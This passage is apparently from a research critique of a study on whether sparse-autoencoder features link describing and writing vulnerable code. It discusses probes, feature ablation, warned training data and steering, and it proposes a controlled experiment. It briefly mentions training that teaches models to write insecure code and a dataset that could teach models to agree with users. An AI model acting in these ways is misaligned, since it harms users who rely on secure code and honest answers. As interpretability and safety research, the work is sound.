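The study doesn't include the natural word baseline, a simple search for risky code patterns. Such a search might do well, because the vulnerable and secure examples seem easy to tell apart. Feature 8684's reported levels don't overlap between the two groups, which would give the feature an AUROC of 1. When researchers match vulnerable code with its repaired version, the two are much harder to separate.

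Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, tested eight code models on C programs. Probes could usually distinguish programs with one kind of flaw from programs with another, with a median AUROC of 0.877, but their best AUROC for distinguishing vulnerable code from repaired code was 0.648. Still, a direction from vulnerable to repaired code put 87% to 88% of pairs in the right order. The repair shifts the activation consistently, but the shift is small compared with the differences between programs.

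The results for Python are similar. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. The probes had AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.85 on the kinds of flaw they were trained on, but they scored the vulnerable function above its repaired version for only 61% to 67% of 147 real vulnerabilities of other kinds.

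These studies used other models and real software, so their scores aren't directly comparable with Enkhbayar's. But they suggest that his secure and vulnerable outputs differed in more than security. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* that such differences can be misleading. They trained five models to distinguish vulnerable functions from unrelated safe ones. Without training in explicit reasoning, the models learned to recognize the kind of code that tends to have flaws rather than the flaws themselves. They wrongly flagged 22% to 30% of new unrelated safe functions, but 94% to 95% of functions whose flaw a developer had already repaired.

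The probe result has a similar weakness. A probe that has learned to recognize vulnerable code should still recognize that code after someone adds a warning, so the transfer from direct to warned outputs tests whether the warning interferes with recognition. A test of the claim would apply the probe to prose about vulnerabilities and to secure code with warnings.

### Removing features during writing and during training

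Enkhbayar set four features (4817, 13950, 1692 and 2527) to zero while the model wrote code, and 88% of the outputs were still vulnerable. Raising the features' levels had no significant effect either. A figure caption identifies the altered feature as 8684 instead, but in either case the experiment gives no evidence that the features help produce vulnerable code. Like Pandey, Enkhbayar attributes the failure to redundancy, but a failed ablation alone cannot show that.

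When Enkhbayar kept the features at zero during training, the rate fell to 0%. Keeping any set of active features at zero might disrupt learning, and Enkhbayar doesn't report the same training with random features set to zero, which would show whether the choice of features mattered. The 0% rate is lower than the 16.7% for untrained Llama. If untrained Gemma has a similar rate, the intervention did more than prevent the model from learning the new examples.

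A model can also reach 0% by writing less code. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) put a comment emphasizing security before each task they gave StarCoder2. The share of its programs that counted as secure rose from 61.3% to 81.7%, but the share of outputs that worked fell from 73.0% to 19.6%, because the model often wrote only comments. Enkhbayar reports only a modest loss on HumanEval, a general coding test, so Enkhbayar's model probably didn't stop writing code altogether. But HumanEval doesn't show whether it still wrote working database queries and logins.

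Enkhbayar also found that prompts asking for secure code had no effect. But the only starting rate given for these tests is 7%, far below the 76.7% after warned training, so there was little room for improvement. Other studies suggest that such prompts have little effect. In *Broken by Default* (2026), an explicit request for security improved results by an average of 4 percentage points.

The study also takes its training rates from Llama and its features from Gemma, so the features could explain the rates only if both models learn from warnings in the same way and represent vulnerable code in the same way. Within Gemma, Enkhbayar replaced activations from prompts that led to vulnerable code with activations from a safe context. The replacement had its strongest effects in the middle layers, but the features come from layer 20 of 26, which is late enough that they may mostly reflect the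 code the model is about to write.

### What survives

The evidence still supports a weaker behavioral claim, that warnings did little to stop the model from learning to write vulnerable code. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication or reply, but an experiment on false facts had a similar result. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on documents that contained false claims and opened with disclaimers, including a statement that the document was meant to make models believe something false. The disclaimers weakened belief in egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible ones.

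The finding doesn't extend to every kind of framing. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes training models on examples of bad behavior while adding a request for that behavior to each training prompt. In one dataset, the correct answer to a math problem always matched the user's guess, which could teach a model to agree with users. Models trained with the added requests showed less of the unwanted behavior on ordinary prompts. One likely reason is that the request gives the model an explanation for the behavior that ordinary prompts lack. Enkhbayar's model, by contrast, learned to write the warning itself.

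The training result would be expected even if describing and doing didn't share a representation, so it doesn't show that they do. Training makes each token of a text more likely given the tokens before it. If "DO NOT USE" comes before vulnerable code in the training text, the model learns to write the warning and then the code, without needing a feature that serves both. A researcher could test how far the code depends on the warning by making the trained model begin its reply with code. If the rate of vulnerable code then fell sharply, the model would have learned the warning and the code as a sequence.

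### An experiment that could decide it

A decisive experiment would use one model for both training and features. Gemma-2-2B would do, or a larger model with public SAEs. The researcher would write a few hundred requests, such as "Write a function that looks up a customer by name," covering at least three kinds of flaw, and collect these replies:

- prose that explains the flaw, and prose of similar length about a neutral subject such as database indexes
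- secure code with a comment explaining the flaw, and the same code with a comment about speed
- vulnerable code with each of those comments
- harmless code that resembles the flaw, such as a query that joins two fixed pieces of text and includes nothing from the user

The model should write as many of these as possible itself. Models already produce much of the necessary variety. In *SecReason* (2026), between 16.7% and 66.7% of the reasoning that led to insecure code on one benchmark included security terms, so models write insecure code both with and without discussing security. The wording of the request also has little effect on how often the code is vulnerable. Across seven models in *CIPHER* (2026), which tests cryptographic code, the code was vulnerable in 76.9% of cases with insecure wording, 74.2% with neutral wording and 71.7% with secure wording. A researcher could therefore vary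 how much a prompt discusses security while the rate of vulnerable code stays nearly the same.

To label the code, the researcher would run it against functional and security tests and drop anything that doesn't work, so that an output containing only comments could not count as secure. The researcher would then compare the scores of a feature or direction within matched pairs. The explanations predict different results:

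| What the feature represents | Prose about the flaw vs. neutral prose | Secure code: comment on the flaw vs. on speed | Comment on speed: vulnerable vs. secure code | Harmless lookalike vs. secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of vulnerabilities | Higher | Higher | Same | Same |
| Writing vulnerable code | Same | Same | Higher | Same |
| General concept of vulnerability | Higher | Higher | Higher | Same |
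| Code pattern | Same | Same | Higher | Higher |

A feature for vulnerable code might respond to such code whether the user or the model wrote it. To test this, the user could paste in vulnerable code and ask the model to repair it. This probably wouldn't lead the model to write many more flaws. In *SoK* (2025), showing six models vulnerable code raised the rate at which they reproduced the flaw by only 1.0% to 5.5%, which was not statistically significant. If the feature were active on the user's code and inactive on the repaired version, it would track the presence of a flaw rather than the act of writing one.

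The scores should come from specific tokens, because security flaws often depend on a few of them, such as the name of an outdated password-hashing method. Wendlinger and colleagues found that in a pair of password functions, the tokens most aligned with their security direction were in the secure version and the least aligned were in the insecure version. The researcher should record the score where the two versions differ and again at a later line that is identical in both, such as the return statement. Prose replies have no such shared line, so every reply could end with the same neutral sentence.

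The baselines would be word counts, averaged input embeddings and a search for the risky code pattern, all tested on kinds of flaw that weren't in the training data. Code from the same software project should never appear in both training and test data, and Wiryadi followed this rule. Pairs from real repairs also need a control for editing, because the secure version is always the later one. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may partly represent code changes in general, and propose comparing it with changes that don't affect security.

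A transfer test would then compute one direction by subtracting the model's activations on neutral prose from those on prose about a flaw, and another by subtracting its activations on secure code from those on vulnerable code. If the model uses a general concept, the prose direction should separate vulnerable from secure code, and the code direction should separate prose about flaws from neutral prose, even for new kinds of flaw. If the code direction represents only a code pattern, it should transfer only to code that contains that pattern.

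Wendlinger's team ran a steering experiment that is a useful example to follow. They showed models a secure and an insecure version of the same code as two answer options, and took the difference in activations between choosing the secure version and choosing the insecure one. Adding this direction while Mistral-7B wrote new code raised the share of outputs that both worked and passed security checks from 44.2% to 48.7%. Subtracting it lowered the share to 37.1%. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the direction raised the share from 49.7% to 52.9%, but subtracting it did not lower the share, which was 50.6%. The Mistral result links choosing secure code to writing it, which is closer to a shared representation than any result for feature 8684. To extend the experiment to describing code, a researcher would use the direction from prose instead, steer only the reply, and compare the effect with that of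 random directions.

The ablation experiment should measure three abilities: writing secure code, recognizing flaws in existing code, and an unrelated skill such as explaining database indexes. Recognition is a suitable measure because models can often spot flaws even when they fail to write secure code. In *Broken by Default*, five models detected 70 of 89 vulnerable outputs when reviewing their own work. Removing a topic feature should impair recognition and leave the code unchanged, while removing a behavior feature should change only the code. Removing a general-concept feature should affect both, but the rate of vulnerable code could rise or fall, because a model may need the concept of a flaw to avoid writing one.

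Finally, the researcher would repeat the training on warned code, direct code, prose about flaws and neutral prose, with several runs of each and about 270 outputs per condition. In some runs, the researcher would hold the candidate features at zero during training, and in others, equally active random features. If both interventions reduced the rate of vulnerable code to 0%, they would have worked by disrupting training in general. If only zeroing the candidate features did so, and those features were also active on prose about flaws, the study would have the evidence it now lacks for a shared representation.
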